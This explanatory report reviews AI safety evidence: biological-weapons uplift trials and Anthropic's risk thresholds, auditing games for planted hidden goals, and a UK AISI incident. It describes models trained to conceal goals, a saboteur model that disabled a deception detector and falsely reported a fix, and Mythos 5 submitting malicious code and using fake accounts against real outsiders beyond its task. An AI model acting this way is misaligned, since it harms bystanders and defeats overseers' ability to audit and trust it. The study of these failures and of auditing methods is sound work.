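| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
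| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

On the main measure, people with language models did very slightly worse. Their success rate was 0.79 times that of people without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by roughly three-quarters, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine people succeeded in total, too few to distinguish between those possibilities.

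Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, much higher than the rates they saw. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The rest of the data shows signs of a modest benefit. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing how few people had finished, and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, also includes the possibility of no effect. Its upper end isn't comparable with Anthropic's slightly higher threshold of 2.8, because Anthropic compared scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared how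 many people completed practical work.

Models that beat experts on virology questions gave novices little help, and Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a novice can't tell when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded a picture of their work to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. It may be easier to learn a manual skill by watching somebody do it. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, although more training in how to use them might have changed that.

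The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn ordinary novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weaker evidence about real attackers. The participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, which made their job easier, but they also couldn't study at home, work together or continue after August. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, which the major developers set up, paid for part of the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the blinding and advance registration would have made the result hard to steer.

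The models have also improved much since then. Researchers have run more trials, which don't all test the same thing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices who worked at a computer on longer coding tasks and on question sets, including the virology set that Sonnet 3.7 had already saturated. Such a study can show whether a model helps novices answer questions, but not whether they could do the work in a laboratory. Anthropic ran two further uplift trials in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable model than Opus 4. One tested virology protocols and the other a catastrophic biology scenario.

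### From scores to a judgement

Suppose a regulator had only the saturated virology question set and the Active Site trial. The question set would show that a new model beats experts, as every leading model has for some time. The trial would show that older models multiplied novices' success by between 0.25 and 2.5. Neither measures what the regulator most needs to know, which is how much more likely an attack becomes if the company releases the model. To estimate that, somebody has to judge how much hands-on skill matters, how many people would attempt an attack, and how much more capable newer models are than those in the trial.

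Anthropic's own staff judge the biological weapons risk of its models, with advice from outside experts, but the company also earns money from releasing those models. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't sure how the help a model gives people in a test translates into help in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

An example from its August 2026 Risk Report shows how loose such a model can be. The estimate concerns weapons much worse than COVID-19 in the hands of well-resourced groups, and it has three parts, which the blogger thezvi set out in *Anthropic Risk Report*:

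| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A given group attempts it | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Somebody uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |

For each group, multiplying the high figures gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, and multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's totals run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and no question set or trial could narrow the range much, because the uncertainty is mostly about what people will do. thezvi thinks even the high figures are too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release.

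### A new threshold for novel weapons

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds with known weapons, and is close to the threshold in the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic now has little doubt about whether its models reach CB-1, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, it judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic has changed its definition.

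Under the old wording, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" the relevant groups. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is hard to distinguish from significant help. Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2, but admitted that this was much less clear than for previous models.

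Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) then updated the threshold. A model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic stated in the *Risk Report* that its models may give significant uplift to such groups but do not meet the new threshold. Those models arguably met the old definition.

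There is a case for the change. Almost any good reference tool might significantly help somebody, so a threshold tied to rare expert talent, which Anthropic thinks is what limits the development of novel weapons, is at least more specific. thezvi accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will now overlook other ways a model could help. The larger complaint is that developers introduced these thresholds as promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that", and such a promise means much less if the company can rewrite the condition as its models approach it. On this view, a company may loosen a rule when it has good evidence, but the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is now.

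The label seems to have mattered less than one might expect. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic did this even though it had placed the model below CB-2. In 2025 the company had also protected Opus 4 more heavily than the planning trial strictly required. Both decisions were cautious, but Anthropic made them at its own discretion, and an outsider reading the policy could not have predicted either from the scores.

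Anthropic holds its latest CB-2 judgement, on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this conclusion depends mostly on the model's failure to show strategic judgement and expert-level ideas when people tested it. Models now score near the maximum on the easier question sets, so the company relies more than before on what a group of experts thinks of a model's advice.

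### Eleven months without classifiers

The classifiers were the main safeguard against misuse that came out of the Opus 4 decision. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these protections, until April 2026, they did not run on any conversations on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers for training. Anthropic had planned from the start to exempt some users from the classifiers, but not these contractors.

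The Next Web, citing the August document, reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had hired and vetted these people, and Anthropic wrote that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes. A software flag meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers would have seen a dangerous conversation only if they went back to the raw transcripts.

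After finding the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

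Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is probably right, since very few people want to build such weapons and fewer would look for a contracting job to do it. But short conversations may still be dangerous, as thezvi argues, because an attacker stuck on one particular problem could need only a single exchange. The search also depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the dangerous conversations.

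Anthropic seems more worried about what else it may have missed. It wrote that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It has also corrected its previous Risk Report, from February 2026, in which it rated the risk as very low while the gap was still open and did not consider the contractor platforms. It now says the risk was low at that time. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to get unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this incident from an outside tip.

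Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap in a report on 14 August 2026, about four months after closing it. Much of the first coverage focused on other parts of the report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), for example, led with an unreleased model and a higher estimate of the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was more careless than other developers.

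## Searching models for planted hidden goals

Tests for biological weapons risk look for an ability the testers have already named. A model could also have a flaw nobody has thought to test for, such as a goal that its developer never intended and that doesn't show in its answers. Researchers test whether auditors would find such a flaw by running an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in a model and keep it secret from the auditors.

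### Four teams and one hidden goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game that many later studies have copied or reused. The hidden goal concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, so a language model can learn to earn high scores with answers that people wouldn't want.

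Anthropic planted the goal in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in two stages (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It first trained the model on invented documents about a fake Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but one was against answers that tell users to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

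Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the procedure on Meta's Llama 3.3 in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They also left five preferences out of the training, but the finished model acted on those too. It had apparently learned to please reward models in general, not just a list of habits.

Four teams investigated Anthropic's model without knowing its hidden goal. Three had the model's parameters and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, as a customer would. The first three teams found the goal, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

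### How the teams found it

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers search these numbers for features, or patterns that correspond to concepts. Each neuron contributes one number to the list and may be involved in several concepts. In a simplified example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 mean "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 mean "bread". Knowing only that neuron 1 is firing therefore isn't enough to distinguish "cat" from "chair".

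A sparse autoencoder is a second program that tries to separate the concepts. It converts the activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then uses *f* to produce an approximate copy of the original, *x̂*. In a common version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first part penalizes a poor copy, the second penalizes a list with many active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. If this works well, each entry stands for one concept, and a researcher can label it by reading the passages that activate it. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* explains that features can also combine into an algorithm, called a circuit. In a circuit for naming the currency used at the Eiffel Tower, a feature for the tower might activate one for France, which would activate one for the euro.

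The auditors used sparse autoencoders to connect the model's odd behaviour to the training documents about reward models. The United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* notes that this worked in some cases where searching the training data by meaning had failed. In other cases, searching by meaning worked about as well.

Researchers also tried a method that needed no access to the model's internals, making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Anthropic had trained it to conceal the goal only when it answered as the assistant, so the user messages it wrote revealed the goal in 1.2 per cent of samples. The rate fell to nearly zero in the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, which trained the model against confessing in a different way, so auditors can't rely on this method.

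The game gives only limited evidence about how access affects auditing. Only one team lacked deeper access, and the other three had both the parameters and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered more. Later evidence suggests it was the data. AI agents that replayed the game succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the fake Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that a sparse autoencoder may work mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. If a goal arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

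### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access and argues that auditors need more than an ordinary interface.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs | Test questions, attacks written by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | More efficient attacks |
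| White-box | Parameters, activations and the ability to fine-tune | Interpretability, searches for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Tracing a flaw to its source, better-aimed tests |

A model accepts too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

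Developers have commercial reasons to prefer black-box audits, which keep their methods private. Casper and colleagues cite a 2021 submission in which Google, lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, wrote that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. It is partly defensible for language models, whose behaviour depends mostly on their parameters rather than their code, but that is a reason to give auditors the parameters as well.

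Security is a better objection, since anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's system without being able to copy the parameters. Outside auditors' access currently depends mostly on their contracts with developers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of auditing, puts more weight on black-box access, which means using the model through its ordinary interface. It treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that it works on any kind of model and shows how the system really behaves. This matters to a regulator, who cares about a strange feature inside a model mainly if it can affect what the model does. But an audit covers only a sample of a model's behaviour, and a model with a hidden goal may behave well in that sample. *Auditing games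 for sandbagging detection*, a December 2025 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that black-box methods had largely failed to detect models trained to underperform on tests, and that the more promising methods needed deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

### AI agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start fresh each time, so researchers can measure how often an auditing method works. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved Anthropic's original game 13 per cent of the time. Single agents tended to stick with an early guess. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent,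 so both rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of flaws in *AuditBench*, with 14 behaviours that included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 by two methods, then used two other methods, separately, to train the resulting models not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

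| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Imitation user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the answer, chosen by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering, which changes the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

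The three best tools are all black-box, which seems to count against Casper and colleagues, although these tools require more control over the input than a chat window gives and worked best on models that had learned their flaw from documents describing it. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent do worse.

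Interpretability tools had the same weakness. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those with the stronger training against confessing. A sparse autoencoder helped the agent find the scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for chat alone. Using a helper model to choose the first words of the answer worked in 15 of 16.

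A tool can make an auditor worse by producing false leads. When the agent steered models towards honesty, their outputs often described faults the models didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. In other runs, the agent saw useful evidence and misread it. Some of these are engineering problems, and progress on them has been quick. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026) reported that a better steering method found 83 to 91 per cent of the behaviours in two groups of AuditBench models, against 42 to 44 per cent without steering. Both groups had learned their flaws from documents, so the method may do less well on AuditBench's harder models.

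All 56 AuditBench models have a planted flaw, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report a flaw in a clean model. Anthropic included clean models in a smaller test of its own pre-release audits. It trained three models to sabotage its work and compared them with two benign ones (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, switched off the code that detects deception and reported that it had fixed the monitor.

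An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly and was more than 97 per cent confident about each of the three saboteurs. The agent's summary had flagged only one of them. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but the summary missed it among thousands of conversations in which even the benign models misbehaved a little.

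This is encouraging, but the case was simple. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and the researcher knew that some of the models might be saboteurs. He rated the benign models less than 50 per cent likely to be saboteurs, though there were some warning signs that a real audit would have followed up.

### Other ways to read a model

Researchers were very excited about sparse autoencoders in 2023 but have since become less confident in them. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might turn out to activate on any vaguely religious passage, or on unrelated text, and different teams got different features from the same model. For practical work such as detecting lies, the features mostly did no better than simpler methods.

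A linear probe checks a model's activations for a chosen concept. To build a probe for cats, a researcher averages the activations from many passages about cats. The probe then measures how closely new activations point in the same direction. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. But a probe detects only the concept it was built to detect, so it is of limited use for finding flaws that nobody has thought of.

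Some researchers have gone back to single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an explanation of a model's behaviour built from neurons can be as compact as one built from a sparse autoencoder's features. This would help an auditor because neurons are already part of the model, while a sparse autoencoder has to be trained separately and may distort what it describes. In November 2026 the research platform behind Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* released data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models. A compact explanation may still be hard to understand, and an auditor might not recognise a hidden goal in it.

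Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, explain a model's activations in text that anyone can read. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. More accurate reconstructions earn a higher reward. With this tool, an auditing agent could find the hidden goal in Anthropic's original game without seeing the training data, which earlier agents had needed.

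But the researchers had applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had already found signs of the goal. At a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned the model's individual biases but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to examine. The descriptions are also usually right about the general subject but contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to recurring themes and check them by other methods.

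Interpretability tools matter most when a model's explanations of its decisions are unreliable. *Pando* (2026) trained 720 models to follow secret decision rules, for example about whether to buy a car. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, methods that measure how strongly each input affects the answer were better at tracking which facts the rule used, while other tools mostly detected which facts were in the question.

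### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge in *AuditBench* that this changes a small, easily read part of the model, whereas a natural flaw might develop gradually and be spread more widely. If so, auditors will do worse on natural flaws than on planted ones.

The training used to plant a flaw can also make the flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had damaged them. The models gave worse answers in ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more useful the logit lens became. This tool shows which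 words a model is likely to produce, judging from a point partway through its computation. An auditing tool's score therefore depends partly on how the test was built. The score can be too high or too low as a result, so a regulator can't correct for the error by lowering every score.

The reply is that only a planted flaw has a known answer. If an auditor examines an ordinary model and finds nothing, the model may be clean or the auditor may have missed something, and nobody can tell which. This is a good reason to keep running auditing games, and researchers can make them more realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues vary the training methods, since nobody knows which best resembles the flaws of future models. Wang and colleagues blend the altered model with the original:

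W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ stands for the original parameters, W₁ stands for the altered ones, and q is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller q gives a more natural model with a weaker flaw.

Auditors have also had some success with flaws that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Output from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led Anthropic to training examples in which somebody had translated only the questions into English, not the answers. However, the tool helped explain a fault that people had already noticed, which is easier than finding an unreported one.

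### What a regulator could certify

An interpretability result can support a specific claim about a specific model if somebody confirms it by another method. With the language fault, a regulator could have inspected the faulty examples directly and asked Anthropic to show that the behaviour stopped after the company removed them. The finding would have been useful even if parts of the tool's description were wrong.

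Certifying a repair made inside the model is much harder. Anthropic found features for security risks and unsafe code in Claude Mythos Preview when the model took overly aggressive actions on a computer. Astral Codex Ten reports that blocking those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it also used them to recognise when it should hold back. A regulator would need to retest a repaired model's behaviour, however convincing the explanation of the repair was.

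No current method can certify that a model has no hidden goal. Marks told VentureBeat that if the best available auditors search a model and find nothing, "that will provide some assurance". How much depends on how often they would have found a goal that was there. Say a regulator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden goal, and the auditors never accuse a clean model. If they would catch a real goal 58 per cent of the time, the chance that one remains after a clean report is

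(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

| Chance of finding a real goal | Similar result on planted flaws | Suspicion after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | AuditBench, hardest models | 8.0% |
| 58% | AuditBench, best tool on all models | 4.5% |
| 90% | Improved steering on easier models | 1.1% |

A clean report from weak auditors barely changes the regulator's view, while one from strong auditors removes most of the suspicion. But every rate in the table comes from planted flaws, and nobody has measured the rate for natural ones. So a developer could cite the bottom row, a critic could cite the top one, and the regulator would have no good way to decide between them.

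## Why newer models behaved better in a UK government test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government's technology department, found a flaw in Claude Mythos 5 that nobody had planted. During a routine test of how well AI agents can hack, the model tried to hack and deceive real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer Anthropic models almost never did this when AISI later put them in similar simulated situations. Anthropic thinks better training may be part of the reason, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested.

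### The July test

The agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and 43 of the runs used Mythos 5. It let the agents use the real internet and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Its *Incident Report* explains that ordinary customers don't get these conditions, which show the most a model can do.

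In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to an open-source software project whose developer had no connection to the test. It used fake accounts to press the developer to accept the code. A human reviewer caught the code, and the project never accepted it.

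AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI's mistakes contributed. In some runs, the instructions wrongly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so an agent had reason to think it couldn't succeed within the rules. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with this fault, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But the model also targeted outsiders in some runs where the instructions were sound. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

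### How much 43 runs can show

Nine runs in 43 is 21 per cent. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 11 to 35 per cent. Even that range is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the runs were independent. But one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

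Now suppose a newer model went through 43 runs without doing anything wrong. If its true rate of bad runs is *p*, the chance of a clean record in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before a clean record became less than 5 per cent likely. The answer is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three:

3 ÷ 43 ≈ 7%

A model that misbehaves in 1 of every 14 runs on average could still complete 43 runs without misbehaving. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, AISI would need about 30,000 runs with no misbehavior.

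Both calculations also assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. If it can recognise a test and behaves better when it does, running the same test more times won't fix the problem.

### What AISI and Anthropic found in October

AISI and Anthropic worked closely on the incident but published separate analyses on 23 October. AISI's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes replaying the most serious case with a program that imitated the internet, so nothing the models did had real effects. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the developer was a real person outside the test. The model continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 added. But when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack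 would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming, with poor arguments, that the developer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the developer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that finish their tasks, even by reasoning badly. They admit that their evidence is indirect, since they don't know the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

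AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the problem was more widespread. Each gave a model a hacking challenge, a record of failed attempts and a clear statement of its target. The researchers counted how often the model then tried to attack an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
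| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out after Mythos 5 and did far better. OpenAI's models got worse, as UK AISI had already reported in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because when the model held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning. It might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

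Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine original runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer models behaved much better. It suggested that improved alignment training may have contributed. AISI could not confidently credit training for the improvement, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that researchers were testing their conduct.

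### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Researchers have several ways to measure it, and these give very different numbers.

| Method | Recent result |
|---|---|
| Read what the model writes while it works | Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of AISI's runs |
| Ask the model afterwards what the task was for | Mythos 5 identified an alignment test 45% of the time |
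| Examine the model's internal computations | In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this shaped what it did |

The first method misses anything the model doesn't write down. The second may overstate awareness, because the question itself suggests that the task had a hidden purpose.

Anthropic uses the third method, in which an investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the awareness affected a particular choice. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 was 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, then rose to 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 in November. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether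 the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because outsiders need that information to correct the test results.

Researchers can also show a model records of tests and of real work and see whether it can tell them apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ability from a model's tendency to mention, unprompted, that it may be in a test. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not do so during a task.

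If a model thinks the network and the people in the test are simulated, it may see no harm in attacking them, in which case the test will overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model behaves better than usual because it thinks researchers are checking its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might attack real outsiders less often than the 32 per cent in the table suggests.

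However, a model can be wrong about being in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 claimed that a real developer was simulated and attacked them. OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model said that nothing was real.

### Better training or recognition of the test?

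Newer Anthropic models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. They raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and models that raise it generally don't attack. Anthropic accepted part of this concern in its August Risk Report, which listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

Some evidence also points to better training. When Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. In another set of simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs with Mythos 5.1 and roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In July, AISI found that more capable models didn't consistently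 cheat more or less on its hacking tests, which it took as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal (UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

This evidence is inconclusive because a model that suspects a test might still write only that the attack is out of scope. In the cheating study, models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

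The size of the improvement offers another clue. Suppose training changed nothing, and Mythos 5.1 behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test but otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60 per cent of runs. If *u* is the share of runs it fails to recognise, then

0.60 × *u* = 0.003, so *u* = 0.005

For recognition alone to explain the improvement in AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise the test in 99.5 per cent of its runs. Its 0.3 per cent rate comes from a single attack in 300 runs, and allowing for chance lowers the required figure to about 97 per cent. That is possible, given how often GPT-6 Astra noticed that its results were fabricated, but it seems unlikely. In Anthropic's simulations, where the rate fell from 80 to 30 per cent, recognition would be needed in only about 63 per cent of runs, so it could more easily explain that result. Some of the improvement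 in AISI's scenarios is probably real, though even a vague suspicion of being tested might make a model more careful, and nobody has measured how much that contributed.

How much test recognition contributed to the good behaviour matters to a regulator. Opus 5.5 misbehaved in none of its 300 runs, which by the rule of three puts its true rate of misbehaviour below about 1 per cent. But if it behaves well only because it recognises tests, the runs it recognised as tests don't show how it acts when it doesn't recognise one.

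| Share of the 300 runs recognised | Runs that still count | Highest plausible rate of attack when the model sees no test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% |
| 50% | 150 | 2% |
| 90% | 30 | 10% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |

(The rule of three is too rough for three runs, so the last row uses the exact formula.)

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on tasks that neither model recognises as a test. If Mythos 5.1 attacked about as often as Mythos 5, its ability to recognise tests would explain the improvement. If it still almost never attacked, training would be the better explanation. A result in between would mean that both had contributed.

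Making the scenarios more convincing would be better than picking out the runs in which Mythos 5.1 wrote nothing about a test, because it might have recognised the test without writing so. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models consider the possibility of a test much less often there than in the standard version of the software. AISI would need something equally convincing for hacking tasks.

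Researchers could also suppress the internal pattern that represents "this is a test" and run the same scenarios again. For comparison, they would have to suppress some unrelated patterns too, because interfering with a model's activations can change its behaviour in other ways. Anthropic could train a copy of Mythos 5.1 without the newer alignment training. If the copy recognised tests as often as the original but attacked more, the difference would come from that training. Anthropic is much better placed than AISI to do this, because it knows how it trained the model.

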